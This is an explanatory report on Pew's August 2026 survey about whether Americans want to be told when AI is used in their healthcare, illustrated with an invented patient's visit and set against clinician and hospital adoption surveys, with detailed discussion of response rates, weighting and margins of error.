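# Americans' wish to be told when AI is used in their healthcare: the Pew survey of August 2026 and the evidence around it

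## What it means for AI to be used in care, and for a patient to be told

In August 2026 the Pew Research Center reported that 72% of U.S. adults think it extremely or very important that a doctor or other healthcare provider who uses AI in their care tells them so. In the same survey, 46% said they were not sure whether any of their providers had ever used it. Pew is a nonprofit, nonpartisan organisation that polls the American public and takes no policy positions.

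"AI in healthcare" covers different kinds of software. Developers train predictive software on the records or images of past patients, and it then produces a score for a new patient or marks a spot on a scan. Generative AI writes text, such as a draft reply to a patient's message. A decision support tool is any software that gives a clinician a score, a finding or a recommendation about a patient, and such tools are older than the present wave of AI. Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025), which presents work by the law professor Michelle Mello and colleagues, gives the automatic electrocardiogram reader as an example. Clinicians do not usually discuss these tools with patients, although the tools affect treatment, so a patient may have had years of software-assisted care without being told.

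### An ordinary visit

Joan, an invented patient, is 61. She takes a daily pill for high blood pressure, has had a cough for five weeks, and phones her doctor's office for an appointment.

The voice that answers a clinic's phone may be a program. ReferralMD (2026), which sells a phone agent, says its agent checks the caller's identity, asks the reason for the visit, offers open times under the clinic's rules, and books the appointment directly in the clinic's scheduling system. Staff write the rules, but nobody approves each booking. Joan talks to the software herself, so she might notice what it is, but she may well take it for a receptionist unless the clinic tells her. Some providers are also putting such agents on lines that take medical questions. Hughes (2026) reports in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* that the North Carolina institute is extending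 one to the nurse triage line at all eight of its locations. In the pilot, the share of calls going directly to nurses fell by nearly two-thirds.

If Joan books through the clinic's online portal instead, she can see the AI. Epic, the leading American vendor of electronic health records, makes an assistant called Emmie that appears in the portal under its own name. Patients type questions to it, such as how to schedule a physical or what a test result means, according to *Community Health Network launches Epic’s Emmie in MyChart* in Becker's Hospital Review.

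Other software may work on the same booking without Joan seeing it. *Mixed-methods evaluation of how a predictive model pilot intervention addresses patient non-attendance* (Laverty, McCawley and colleagues, 2025) studies a program at a group of English public hospitals that uses appointment details and each patient's appointment history to score their chance of missing an appointment from 0 to 1. Clerical staff phone the high scorers first to confirm that they are coming and to offer help such as transport or an interpreter. The patient notices only a reminder call from a person. *Estimated no-show rate from the electronic record strongly correlates with endoscopy no-show*, a study of the equivalent score in Epic's system, suggests that clinics could also add an extra slot to a session when the expected number of absences passes a threshold. If everyone then turns up, Joan waits longer and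 has no way to know why.

Before Joan arrives, her doctor can call up a list of topics for the visit, such as screening tests that are due. Epic announced a system of this kind in August 2026. TechTarget's *Epic unveils AI-driven Ergo Visit at 2026 UGM* (2026) describes one part of it, which compares the patient with similar people in a database of 320 million de-identified records. The doctor can see how common a diagnosis is among them, whether other diagnoses more often fit the same symptoms, and which treatments those people had. The doctor reads this and makes the decision, while Joan sees her doctor looking at a screen, as at every visit.

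During an appointment, a doctor may use an ambient AI scribe, software that records the visit and drafts the clinical note. KFF Health News, in *Doctors Increasingly See AI Scribes in a Positive Light. But Hiccups Persist*, describes a check-up at a Pennsylvania practice that uses one. Typically, the patient gives verbal permission, a phone records the conversation, and the software arranges it into the sections of a note, leaving out small talk but keeping details such as a relative's recent cancer diagnosis. The doctor later reviews and signs the note. The review matters because the draft sometimes contains things that were never said, such as a plan to refer the patient to a neurologist. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, is wary of relying on that check because, as he told KFF Health News, "Humans stink at maintaining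 vigilance over time."

Joan has a fair chance of noticing the scribe even if nobody asks her permission. Dina Capalongo, the Pennsylvania doctor, now has to speak her examination findings aloud so that the scribe can include them in the note, and her patients find this interesting. But Joan may not notice everything the scribe does. TechTarget's *Epic's AI Charting goes live* (2026) explains that Epic's version also recommends orders to the doctor. A patient who has agreed to note-taking may therefore not know that a decision support tool is also running during the visit.

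Joan's doctor sends her for a chest X-ray. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* (Chendeb El Rai, Far and colleagues, 2026) reviews where software can be used from this point on. It can move scans that look urgent up the radiologist's list, and it can mark possible findings, such as lung nodules, for the radiologist to consider. The radiologist checks both, but Joan will probably never meet the radiologist. She gets her result sooner if the software moves her scan up the list and later if it moves other people's scans ahead of hers, but the wait itself wouldn't show her that AI was involved.

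Software can also act on the finished report. In TechTarget's *Epic doubles down on AI growth with rapid capability expansion*, Epic's chief medical officer, Jackie Gerhart, describes an AI tool for chest X-rays. When a report recommends following up an incidental finding, the tool reads the recommendation, enters it in the patient's record and schedules the appointment, which a patient like Joan would find on her calendar.

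Suppose Joan's X-ray shows pneumonia and she spends two nights in hospital. Software may calculate a risk score in the background the whole time. Mello's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* describes an invented tool, VitalSign, that looks for early signs of sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to an infection. It scans 60 factors in the patient's record every 15 minutes and alerts the nurse when the predicted risk reaches 25%. The nurse can check an alert by looking at the patient, but if the score stays at 24%, there is no alert to check. Joan cannot tell from her bed whether a nurse is on routine rounds or responding to an alert.

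Back home, Joan opens the portal to find her blood test results and a message from her doctor explaining them. *AI tool assists doctors in sharing lab results* (Armitage, 2025) describes how generative AI drafts such messages at Stanford Health Care. The tool explains the results in plain language, and the physician reviews the draft and edits it if necessary before sending it. Joan could not tell from the message whether AI had drafted it. Christopher Sharp, Stanford's chief medical information officer, told Armitage that patients had thanked him for always commenting on their results, because it made them feel better. He expects the tool to make those comments easier to write. A patient who takes the comment as a sign of her doctor's attention may be right, since the doctor did read it, but she is probably wrong about who wrote it. Clinics use similar software to draft replies to patients'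 questions. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians in live pilots nearly always edited those drafts before sending them. The drafts also tended to be longer than replies clinicians wrote themselves, though a patient could infer little from the length of a single message.

Last, her blood pressure pills run out. If Joan lives in Utah, she may be able to renew them through a pilot run by the company Doctronic. She proves her identity, picks the drug from her earlier prescriptions and answers questions about side effects and changes in her health, and the software decides whether to recommend a renewal. It cannot start a new treatment or change a dose. She knows she is using AI, because she went to the company's website for it. She may not know whether a doctor reviews the result, since that depends on when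 she renews. The plan at launch was for doctors to review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug and for the software to handle later ones alone, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. In October 2026 a doctor still had to approve every renewal, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the pilot. The reviewing doctors had agreed with 91% of the renewals the software recommended.

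A newer Utah pilot, for acne creams, goes further. AI writes the prescriptions, though each carries a clinician's name. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a physician reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out, and reviews the next 400 patients' prescriptions weekly, after they go out. The physician then spot-checks at least a tenth of prescriptions each month.

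### What the clinic could tell her

Pew asked how important it is that a provider "tells" the patient. A spoken sentence, a form, a poster and a label on a message all count as disclosure, but they leave Joan knowing very different things.

A general notice gives Joan the least information. Patients don't have to respond to it, and care goes ahead unless they object. Many offices now just post a sign in the waiting room or add a line to the check-in paperwork saying that they use an AI scribe, the physician Mitch Liester writes in *The AI Scribe in Your Doctor's Office*. Britain's National Health Service has a broader notice, which explains how AI may play a part in patients' care and treats their consent as implied, according to *Radiology artificial intelligence for prioritized imaging and diagnosis of lung cancer*, an interview study from Northern Ireland. Joan would learn from a notice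 like that that her clinic may use AI somewhere, but she would have to ask whether it was used on her X-ray. She may not learn even that much if the notice is in the paperwork. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* points out that clinic forms have grown so long that patients rarely read or understand them.

When a particular use is disclosed, Joan learns which part of her own care involves AI. Her doctor might mention that software marked a spot on her X-ray and that the radiologist looked at it and thinks it is an old scar. The lab message might end with a line saying that AI drafted it and her doctor reviewed it. She can then ask how sure the radiologist is about the scar, or phone the office about a sentence in the message that seems wrong. She cannot prevent either use, because the software has already run. With the phone agent, however, she can ask for a person before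 it has done anything if the call opens with a statement that the voice is automated.

Informed consent requires more of both clinician and patient. It is the patient's agreement after being told what matters to the decision. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a review of legal and ethical questions in the specialty, lists what this information would include for an AI tool: its purpose, its role relative to the clinician's, its important limitations, the alternatives, the possibility of error, human oversight, and how data are handled.

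In practice, the doctor commonly asks at the start of a visit whether the patient is OK with an AI scribe helping with the notes, and takes a spoken yes as enough, as KFF Health News explains in *Can I Opt Out of Having My Doctor Take Notes With AI?* Joan's yes is real permission, but she hasn't been told that the notes may contain invented details, or that the company may use data from her visit to improve its software. The clinic also has to decide how long her consent lasts. Kathiramalai, Davis and Schaller (2026), in *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations*, distinguish consent each time the scribe runs from consent given once for all future visits. If Joan is asked only once, she may have forgotten by next spring that she agreed.

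An opt-out is the patient's right to refuse the tool and still receive care. A clinic can provide one without telling the patient about the tool, and vice versa. Opting out of a scribe should be easy. The patient can ask the doctor to pause it for a sensitive subject, and if she declines it altogether, the doctor will probably go back to typing. In New Atlas' *AI medical scribe consent raises patient rights concerns*, however, a patient in Australia describes politely declining a scribe called Heidi and being told by the doctor that he would not conduct the consultation without it. That doctor asked for consent but offered no opt-out. Mayo Clinic, by contrast, uses a scribe for conversations between nurses and patients, even in emergency rooms, that runs unless the patient opts out, according to Liester. A patient can use that opt-out only if she knows about the recording.

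Elsewhere in Joan's visit, refusal gets harder the further the software is from her. A person can take her booking, and her doctor can write the lab message from scratch. A radiologist can read her X-ray without the markings, though the software may already have set its place in the queue. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* says that clinicians should respect a refusal when a clinically reasonable alternative exists, and that refusing should not lead to unjustified delay or worse care. In Mello's example, before the sepsis tool arrived, nurses screened each patient at the start of the shift, by observation and with a simpler calculator. That routine is presumably the alternative to the sepsis score. Whether screening once a shift is a reasonable substitute for scoring every 15 minutes is a medical question that Joan can hardly settle as a patient.

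## What Pew asked and what Americans answered

Pew asked how important it is that a provider tells patients about AI, whether a provider should tell them about each of six uses, and how much say people feel they have. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reported the answers on 25 August. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a longer report from the same survey published the same day, described the method.

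### Who answered

The respondents all belong to the American Trends Panel, a standing group of U.S. adults whom Pew recruited at random and surveys repeatedly. This survey, the panel's Wave 195, ran from 22 to 28 June 2026. Of the 3,488 people who took part, 3,362 answered online and 126 spoke to an interviewer by telephone. People could answer in English or Spanish, and Pew offered each of them $5 to $20, depending on how hard people like them are to reach.

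People can't sign up for the panel themselves. Since 2018 Pew has drawn households at random from the Postal Service's list of addresses, which covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, and mailed them a letter with a reward in advance. It asks for the adult with the next birthday, so that the person who joins isn't simply the one most eager to take part. Pew recruited earlier members by calling random phone numbers. The survey covers only adults who live outside institutions, so it leaves out nursing-home residents, who use a lot of healthcare.

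Pew invited every non-Hispanic Asian member of the panel, rather than a sample, to get enough responses to report their answers separately. As a result, 540 respondents, about 15%, are Asian. That is more than twice the Asian share of the adult population, so Pew gives each of their answers less weight in the national figures.

### How 86% becomes 3%

Pew invited 4,069 panel members to this survey and 3,488 completed it, a response rate of 86%. But most of the people Pew had ever approached had either never joined the panel or left it long before June. Kikuchi and colleagues also report a cumulative response rate of 3%, which counts those earlier losses.

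Imagine that Pew approaches 1,000 people with its recruitment survey. About 12% respond, which makes 120. Pew invites them to join the panel and 74% agree, leaving 89. By the start of Wave 195 only 40% of the people who had agreed were still active, or about 36. Then 86% of those complete the survey, and 31 of the original 1,000 are left:

0.12 × 0.74 × 0.40 × 0.86 ≈ 0.031

The other 969 may feel differently about AI and doctors. Pew tries to correct for this by weighting, or counting some people's answers more than others'. If adults without a college degree make up a smaller share of the respondents than of the population, Pew gives each of their answers more weight until the shares match. It does this for age, sex, education, race and ethnicity, region, religion, party, internet use and volunteering, and for whether and how people voted in 2024. About 55% of the people in the raw sample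 use chatbots, but weighting lowers Pew's estimate for the country to 51%.

Weighting can correct for having too few people of some kind in a sample, but it doesn't help if those who answer surveys think differently from those who don't. Suppose some retired women joined the panel partly because they like to know what is going on. Pew can give retired women the right total weight, but the survey would still lack the views of those who threw the letter away.

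*How Social Processes Distort Measurement* found this with volunteer work in the American Time Use Survey, which takes its sample from people who have already answered another government survey. The earlier answers showed how much people volunteered, whether or not they went on to take part. Those who took part had reported much more volunteering than those who didn't, even within the same demographic groups. Pew can correct for volunteering because government figures show how common it is, but there is no such figure for how many people like their doctor to tell them things.

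In principle, the 72% could be badly off. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, work out the worst case for election polls, where response rates can be even lower than Pew's (about 1.4% in one New York Times poll they discuss). If *r* is the response rate and *m* is the share of respondents who give some answer, the true share is *m* × *r* if none of the non-respondents would have given that answer, and *m* × *r* + (1 − *r*) if all of them would have. For Pew's headline figure, *m* is 0.72 and *r* is 0.03, so the true figure could be anywhere from 2% to 99%.

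A bigger sample would not narrow that range. Pew's margin of error of 1.8 points at 95% confidence accounts only for chance in who was sampled, and Dominitz and Manski object to pollsters giving such a figure alone. They say a pollster who knows nothing about the people who don't respond should report the midpoint of the range, here about 51%, with a total margin of error of about 48 points.

But pollsters do know something about the people who don't respond. In 2021 Pew Research Center compared its panel's answers on 26 topics with government data, mostly from surveys with response rates of about 50% or more. The panel was off by 4 points on average. It put the share of adults with at least one COVID-19 vaccine dose at 67%, and the official figure was 66%. It did worse on voting, where 77% said they had voted in 2020 but only 66% of adults had. Its largest error was on retirement accounts,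 where its figure was 53% and the official one was 32%. In Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*, three panels that recruit at random missed official figures by 2.6 points on average, compared with 5.8 points for three samples of people who had opted in online.

An error of 4 points would hardly matter here. Even an error of 21 points, as large as the one on retirement accounts, would only lower the share of adults who say disclosure is extremely or very important from 72% to 51%. A majority probably does hold this view, though the exact figure is less certain. But these checks mostly concern facts about people's lives, and there is no official record of people's wishes to compare with their answers.

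### How important it is to be told

The main question begins "How important do you think it is that a doctor or other healthcare provider" and ends "tells you if they are using artificial intelligence (AI) in your healthcare?" In the full results from Pew Research Center (2026), the answers were:

| Answer | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Extremely important | 44% |
| Very important | 27% |
| Somewhat important | 16% |
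| Not too important | 5% |
| Not at all important | 2% |
| Not sure | 6% |

The rounded figures for the top two answers add up to 71%, but Pew reports 72% because of rounding. For example, 44.4% and 27.3% would round to 44% and 27%, but their sum, 71.7%, would round to 72%.

Fewer than half of Americans, 44%, said disclosure is "extremely important", and only 7% said it is not too important or not at all important. Galen Stocking, an associate director of research at Pew, overstated the first result when he told CBS News that people overall say disclosure is "extremely important", according to CBS News' *Americans wary of AI in healthcare for diagnoses and insurance claims*.

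The order of the answers probably had little effect on the results. Pew showed the scale from "extremely" down to "not at all" to a randomly chosen group and reversed it for everyone else. If some people just picked whatever came first, their answers should roughly cancel out. Pew also listed "not sure" as an option, so people without an opinion did not have to invent one.

### Which uses people want to hear about

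Pew also asked a random half of the sample, 1,737 people, whether "a healthcare provider or their office should tell you" if AI is being used for each of six tasks, presented in random order.

| Use of AI | Yes | No | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyze medical scans | 81% | 10% | 9% |
| Make a diagnosis | 81% | 10% | 9% |
| Explain lab results | 80% | 11% | 9% |
| Take notes during an appointment | 72% | 18% | 9% |
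| Order prescription refills | 64% | 25% | 10% |
| Schedule an appointment | 56% | 33% | 10% |

Pew's published results give no margin of error for this half, but one can estimate it. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so half as many people means a margin about 1.4 times as wide:

1.8 × √(3,488 ÷ 1,737) ≈ 2.6 points

That agrees with Pew Research Center's *Methodology* for a July report from the same wave, which gives a margin of error of 2.6 points for the 1,777 women in the survey. That margin is for a result near 50%, and it falls to about 2 points for a result near 80%.

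Scans, diagnosis and lab results are therefore statistically tied, and the drops to note-taking, refills and scheduling are too big to be chance. The 72% for note-taking matches the headline question's figure only by coincidence, because the two questions offered different answer choices.

The same people answered about all six tasks, and the share who want to be told about AI that analyzes their scans is 25 points higher than the share for scheduling. At least a quarter of adults therefore want to be told about scans but did not say yes for scheduling. Yam and colleagues make a similar distinction, describing scans, diagnosis and lab results as uses that can directly affect care, and scheduling and refills as behind-the-scenes administration.

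That description of scheduling doesn't fit every clinic. Software that suggests free slots to a receptionist works behind the scenes, but a voice agent, like the one that may have answered Joan's call, talks to the patient directly. "Schedule a medical appointment" covers both, and people who pictured a calendar program might have answered differently if they had pictured a voice on the phone.

The yes-or-no format may also have pushed all six figures up. *Acquiescence bias inflates estimates of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions* examines survey respondents' tendency to answer "yes" more readily than "no", whatever the question. In Pew's list, "yes" always meant wanting disclosure and always came first. This bias can't easily explain why the figure for scans is 25 points higher than the figure for scheduling, since both questions had the same format. Scheduling's 56%, however,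 would no longer be a majority if it were seven points too high, whether because of this bias or because of who answers surveys. The figures for scans, diagnosis and lab results would still be majorities after an error several times that size.

### How much say people have, and want

Pew then asked everyone how much say they think they have in whether a provider uses AI in their care. Nine percent answered "a great deal", 8% "quite a bit", 16% "some", 34% "not too much" and 20% "none", and 14% were not sure. Pew reports "not too much" and "none" together as 53% rather than 54% because of rounding.

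Pew also asked people to choose between two statements. 63% said they would like more say, 21% said they are comfortable with how much they have, and 16% were not sure. The share who want more say is ten points larger than the share who feel they have little or none, so at least one adult in ten wants more say while believing they already have some, or not knowing whether they do.

These answers go further than the ones on disclosure. A poster about the AI scribe would inform Joan but give her no say. For that, she would need to be able to refuse, through informed consent or an opt-out, or at least to choose another doctor. If that is what people meant by more say, the 63% is evidence that many would not be satisfied with a notice, but it is fairly weak evidence because Pew did not ask what having more say would involve. A person could want a signature on a form, a chance to object, or just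 a doctor who listens. Also, 46% did not know whether a provider had used AI in their care, so many were judging their say over something they could not be sure had happened to them.

### Differences between groups

In every group that Pew Research Center reports, a majority says disclosure is extremely or very important. The share is 74% among women and 68% among men. It rises with age, from 68% of adults under 30 to 76% of those 65 and over. It does not change steadily with education. It is 67% among people with a high school diploma or less, 75% among those with some college and among college graduates, and 70% among people with a postgraduate degree. It is 75% among White adults, 67% among Black adults, 66% among Hispanic adults and 62% among Asian adults.

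Some of these gaps could be due to chance. The margin of error on the gap between two groups is the square root of the sum of their squared margins, so it is larger than either group's own margin. For men (2.7 points) and women (2.6 points) it is about 3.7 points, so the six-point gap between them is probably real. For college graduates (3.8) and postgraduates (4.4) it is about 5.8, so the five-point gap between them may be due to chance. The gaps between White adults and each of the other three groups are larger than their margins of error.

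Race and ethnicity make a bigger difference on the six tasks. These are the shares who said a provider should tell them:

| Use of AI | White | Asian | Hispanic | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyze medical scans | 85% | 84% | 78% | 65% |
| Make a diagnosis | 86% | 83% | 72% | 64% |
| Explain lab results | 84% | 77% | 75% | 65% |
| Take notes during an appointment | 75% | 67% | 69% | 62% |
| Order prescription refills | 65% | 63% | 64% | 58% |
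| Schedule an appointment | 57% | 53% | 60% | 46% |

These figures come from small groups. The whole survey had 1,920 White, 540 Asian, 501 Hispanic and 349 Black respondents, and Pew would have asked only about half of each group this question, so the figures for Black adults come from about 175 people. Widening Pew's margins of error by the same factor of 1.4 gives about 3 points for White adults, 7 for Hispanic adults, and 8 for Black and Asian adults.

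For diagnosis, the 22-point gap between White and Black adults and the 14-point gap between White and Hispanic adults are both far larger than chance would produce. The three-point gap between White and Asian adults is too small to indicate a real difference. The eight-point gap between Hispanic and Black adults is also too small to say with confidence that Hispanic adults want to be told about AI diagnosis more than Black adults do. Scheduling is the only task for which the share wanting to be told falls below half in any group. It is 46% among Black adults, but the margin of error is 8 points, so the true figure could well be over half.

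Looking only at the "yes" answers also makes Black and Hispanic adults seem more opposed to disclosure than they are. On diagnosis, 15% of Black adults and 13% of Hispanic adults were not sure, compared with 7% of White adults. Among people who gave a definite answer, about 92% of White adults, 84% of Hispanic adults and 78% of Black adults said yes. Excluding those who were not sure narrows the gap between White and Black adults from 22 points to 14. The gap is still sizeable, and Pew does not explain it. Age might explain a little of it, since White adults are older on average and older people care somewhat more about disclosure, but the differences by age are much too small to explain most of it.

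Pew interviewed in English and Spanish, and it warns that its estimates for Asian adults represent English speakers only. The figures therefore don't show what Asian patients who speak little English want, though these patients may depend more than most on what the clinic chooses to explain. The extra invitations also improved precision less than one might expect. The full survey's margin of error is 5.9 points for both the 540 Asian and the 349 Black respondents, presumably because the Asian respondents needed more uneven weights.

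Americans' sense of control also differs by race. Sixty percent of White adults think they have little or no say over a provider's use of AI, compared with 43% of Black, 42% of Asian and 40% of Hispanic adults. Twenty-seven percent of Hispanic adults feel they have quite a bit or a great deal of say, compared with 12% of White adults. These figures measure impressions, so they don't show that clinics give Hispanic patients more choice.

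### What the questions leave open

The questionnaire, which Pew Research Center (2026) published with the results, does not define AI. A respondent may have thought of ChatGPT, a robot surgeon or the program that reads an electrocardiogram. It is hard to know how many of the 72% would want a doctor to mention the electrocardiogram program.

Earlier questions may have influenced what people pictured. Before asking about doctors, Pew asked everyone whether they use AI chatbots, and then whether chatbots do more to help or to hurt people who turn to them for loneliness, depression or stress. It also asked people who use chatbots for health how comfortable they would be sharing personal health information with one. Some other questions came in between, but by the time respondents reached the one about their doctor, they had spent a few minutes thinking about chatbots and their possible harms.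 Pew says that earlier questions often affect answers to later ones. Here the likeliest effect is to make disclosure seem more important, but Pew did not report a test with a different order, so the size of any effect is unknown. If Pew repeats the question, its placement will matter, and Pew recommends keeping the wording the same and the context similar when measuring change over time.

Pew also didn't tell people whether a human would check the AI's work. "Make a diagnosis" could mean that software decides alone, or that it suggests something for the doctor to consider, as most of the tools in Joan's visit do. The difference probably matters to people. Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, an October 2026 report on the same respondents, found that 60% were open to AI analyzing scans with a final human review and only 6% to AI doing it alone. Someone who wants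 to be told when AI makes a diagnosis may mean that they want to be warned if no doctor is involved.

Telling patients about AI takes time, and a doctor who explains the scribe, the triage software and the drafted message has less time for the patient's symptoms. Pew did not ask whether people would give up part of a visit to hear about AI, or wait longer for a result. Nor did it ask about other disclosures, such as whether a doctor should mention that a trainee read the scan. Perhaps 72% would call that very important too. Without a comparison, it is difficult to tell whether people are concerned about AI in particular or generally like to be informed.

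Finally, Pew did not say what "tells you" means. The main question suggests a doctor speaking to a patient, while the six-task question also allows for the doctor's office to do the telling. People who want very different forms of disclosure could all have answered "extremely important". A clinic that puts a poster in its waiting room and one that asks for a signature before every use of AI could therefore both claim to be doing what the public wants. Some people may also have taken "should" in the six-task question to mean that the law ought to require disclosure, and others only that a considerate doctor would mention it.

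## Whether patients know: their reports set against clinicians' reports of use

After its questions on disclosure and control, Pew Research Center asked people whether, to the best of their knowledge, any doctors or other providers had ever used AI as part of their healthcare. In the full results, 16% answered yes, 37% no and 46% not sure.

### What patients report

The opening words make the "no" answers hard to interpret. Of two people who have never heard of any AI in their care, one could honestly answer "no", meaning "not that I know of", and the other "not sure", meaning that they can't rule it out.

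The questions just before this one may also have affected the answers. Half the sample had recently gone through the list of six tasks, from scheduling to diagnosis, which may have reminded some of them of a scribe or made others less certain. Pew's published results don't separate the two halves.

The answers vary with education, though not in the way one might expect:

| Education | Yes | No | Not sure |
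|---|---|---|---|
| Postgraduate degree | 25% | 27% | 48% |
| College degree | 22% | 33% | 44% |
| Some college | 15% | 37% | 48% |
| High school or less | 11% | 43% | 46% |

Postgraduates are about as likely to be unsure as people whose education ended at high school, but more of them say yes and fewer say no. If education simply made people better informed about their care, we would expect fewer postgraduates to be unsure.

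People with more education may recognise AI more readily when they encounter it and be more hesitant to rule it out when they don't. They may also go to healthcare providers that use more of it. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, found that hospitals with many patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, were more likely to have no plans for generative AI. Pew's figures aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

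Pew then asked the 607 people who had said yes how well they understand how AI has been used in their care. Five percent answered "extremely well" and 17% "very well", which makes 22%. Another 44% said "somewhat well", and 32% said "not too well" or "not at all well". As a share of all adults, those who know of AI in their care and feel they understand it extremely or very well are a small group:

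0.16 × 0.22 ≈ 0.035

That is about 3.5%, or one adult in 28. These people were rating themselves, and Pew did not test what they knew.

### What clinicians and hospitals report

The best-known figure for doctors' use of AI comes from the American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest doctors' organisation. In a press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, the AMA announced that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices, more than double the 38% in 2023.

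The survey itself supports a lower number than 81%. For its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), the AMA gave physicians a list of 17 uses of AI in January and early February and asked which they currently incorporate into their practice. Of the 1,342 who answered, 72% chose at least one, 9% were uncertain which uses their practice offers, and 19% reported none. The 81% combines the first two groups, which the report labels "awareness or use". The AMA dropped "awareness" in its release and called them all users.

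So the AMA counted physicians who weren't sure as users. By the same rule, Pew could have announced that 62% of patients report awareness or use of AI in their care. The rule also exaggerates the growth since 2023, because that year's survey had no "uncertain" option and its 38% includes only physicians who named a use. Comparing 38% with 72% is fairer and still shows use nearly doubling, although the AMA has lengthened the list of uses since then.

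The uses themselves matter more for patients than the total does. These are the most common ones in the AMA survey:

| Use of AI | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, medical charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Chart summaries | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patient portal messages | 9% | 19% |
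| Translation | 14% | 18% |
| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

Patients would rarely see clinicians' most common use of AI. If Joan's doctor reads an AI summary of new blood pressure guidelines on Sunday and changes Joan's pill on Monday, AI has had some influence on her treatment, but neither of them would necessarily call this using AI in her healthcare.

A newer survey, from the West Health-Gallup Center on Healthcare in America, found a higher figure. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) reports that 89% of 1,007 clinicians said they had used AI for work in the past year, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. Among primary care doctors, 78% use it to look up medications and 76% to look up symptoms and conditions. Some 53% have used it to review test results or images, and 45% to record and transcribe appointments.

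Both surveys could be right despite the gap between 72% and 89%. A doctor who tried a chatbot for work twice last spring has used AI in the past year, but might not call it part of the practice now. Clinicians may also have started using more AI between the two surveys.

Neither figure shows how often clinicians use AI, which affects how many patients it reaches. TechTarget's *Survey: GenAI governance falling behind rapid provider adoption* covers a March 2026 poll of 203 physicians and 152 nurses, in which 48% said they use generative AI at work every day and another 24% every week. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that by November, more than half of physicians in a Doximity survey were using AI daily. Companies that sell products to clinicians published both surveys, so the results should be read with a little caution, but they are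 similar.

Hospitals' reports cover software that an individual doctor might not think to mention. In 2024, 71% of hospitals reported using predictive AI within their electronic records, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*. The vast majority of those used it to predict inpatients' outcomes, as a sepsis score does, and to identify high-risk outpatients. Generative AI was less common that year. Everson and colleagues, from the federal health department and the University of Minnesota, found that 31.5% of 2,174 hospitals used it and another 24.7% planned to within a year. It has since become more common than predictive AI, as the newer study's title indicates.

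Hospital figures miss the AI tools that staff bring in themselves, which a hospital's chief information officer may not know about. In a Philips survey of 202 American healthcare professionals, 72% said they use personal AI tools when the ones their health system provides fall short, according to TechTarget's *AI adoption in healthcare moves faster than readiness*.

The share using AI is much smaller when businesses are counted instead of people or hospitals. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a summary of Census Bureau data by the consultancy Kent Applied, reports that 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI in late September and early October 2026. A dentist working alone counts as one business, and the sector includes child day care. If large employers are more likely to use AI, most clinicians could be using it while most businesses in the sector are not.

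### Why the figures cannot be subtracted

Pew's 16% is a share of the public and Gallup's 89% is a share of clinicians, so the 73-point difference between them is not the share of patients who have had AI used in their care without knowing.

If nine of a town's ten clinicians used AI last year, the share of clinicians using it is 90%, however many patients were involved. If each of the nine used it once, to check a drug for one patient, AI played a part in the care of at most nine people. But if one of them is a radiologist whose software sorts every scan from the local hospital, that radiologist alone could account for thousands. The figures on daily use make such rare use unlikely for the country as a whole, but even a doctor who uses AI every day may use it for only two or three of that day's patients.

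Gallup also asked clinicians about the past year, while Pew asked patients about their whole lives. Someone who hasn't seen a doctor since 2023 could still answer yes to Pew, and a person who sees six specialists has many more chances to encounter AI than one who goes for a yearly check-up. So the share of patients whose care has ever involved AI could exceed the share of clinicians who used it last year.

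The AMA gave physicians a list of what counts as AI, but Pew did not define the term for patients. Matt Hollingsworth, chief executive of Carta Healthcare, which makes software for providers, described the problem in Fierce Healthcare's *Most U.S. patients don't trust AI in healthcare settings*: "AI is AI until people use it, and then it's just technology." Hollingsworth counts MRI and CT scanners as AI, and by that definition nearly every patient who has had a scan should have answered yes.

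Carta's 2023 poll found that nearly four in five patients did not know whether their provider was using AI. Carta asked about a provider's use at the time, while Pew asked about any use of AI in a person's care to date, so Pew's lower figure of 46% does not show that patients have become better informed.

### An invented example with two doctors

The following numbers are made up and show only how three quantities can differ: doctors who use AI, patients whose care involves it, and patients who know it does.

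Take 100 patients like Joan, who each see a family doctor and a cardiologist once. The family doctor uses an ambient AI scribe in 20% of visits and always tells the patient. The cardiologist uses software that summarises the patient's record before 40% of visits, and never brings it up. If the two are unrelated, the patients divide like this:

| What happened | Patients | Know of any AI? |
|---|---|---|
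| Scribe and record summary | 8 | Yes, the scribe |
| Scribe only | 12 | Yes |
| Record summary only | 32 | No |
| Neither | 48 | No |

Both doctors use AI, so in a survey 100% of them would report using it. AI was part of the care of 52 patients, and 20 of them know it. Subtracting the patients' 20% from the doctors' 100% gives a gap of 80 points, but only 32 patients had AI used in their care without knowing it.

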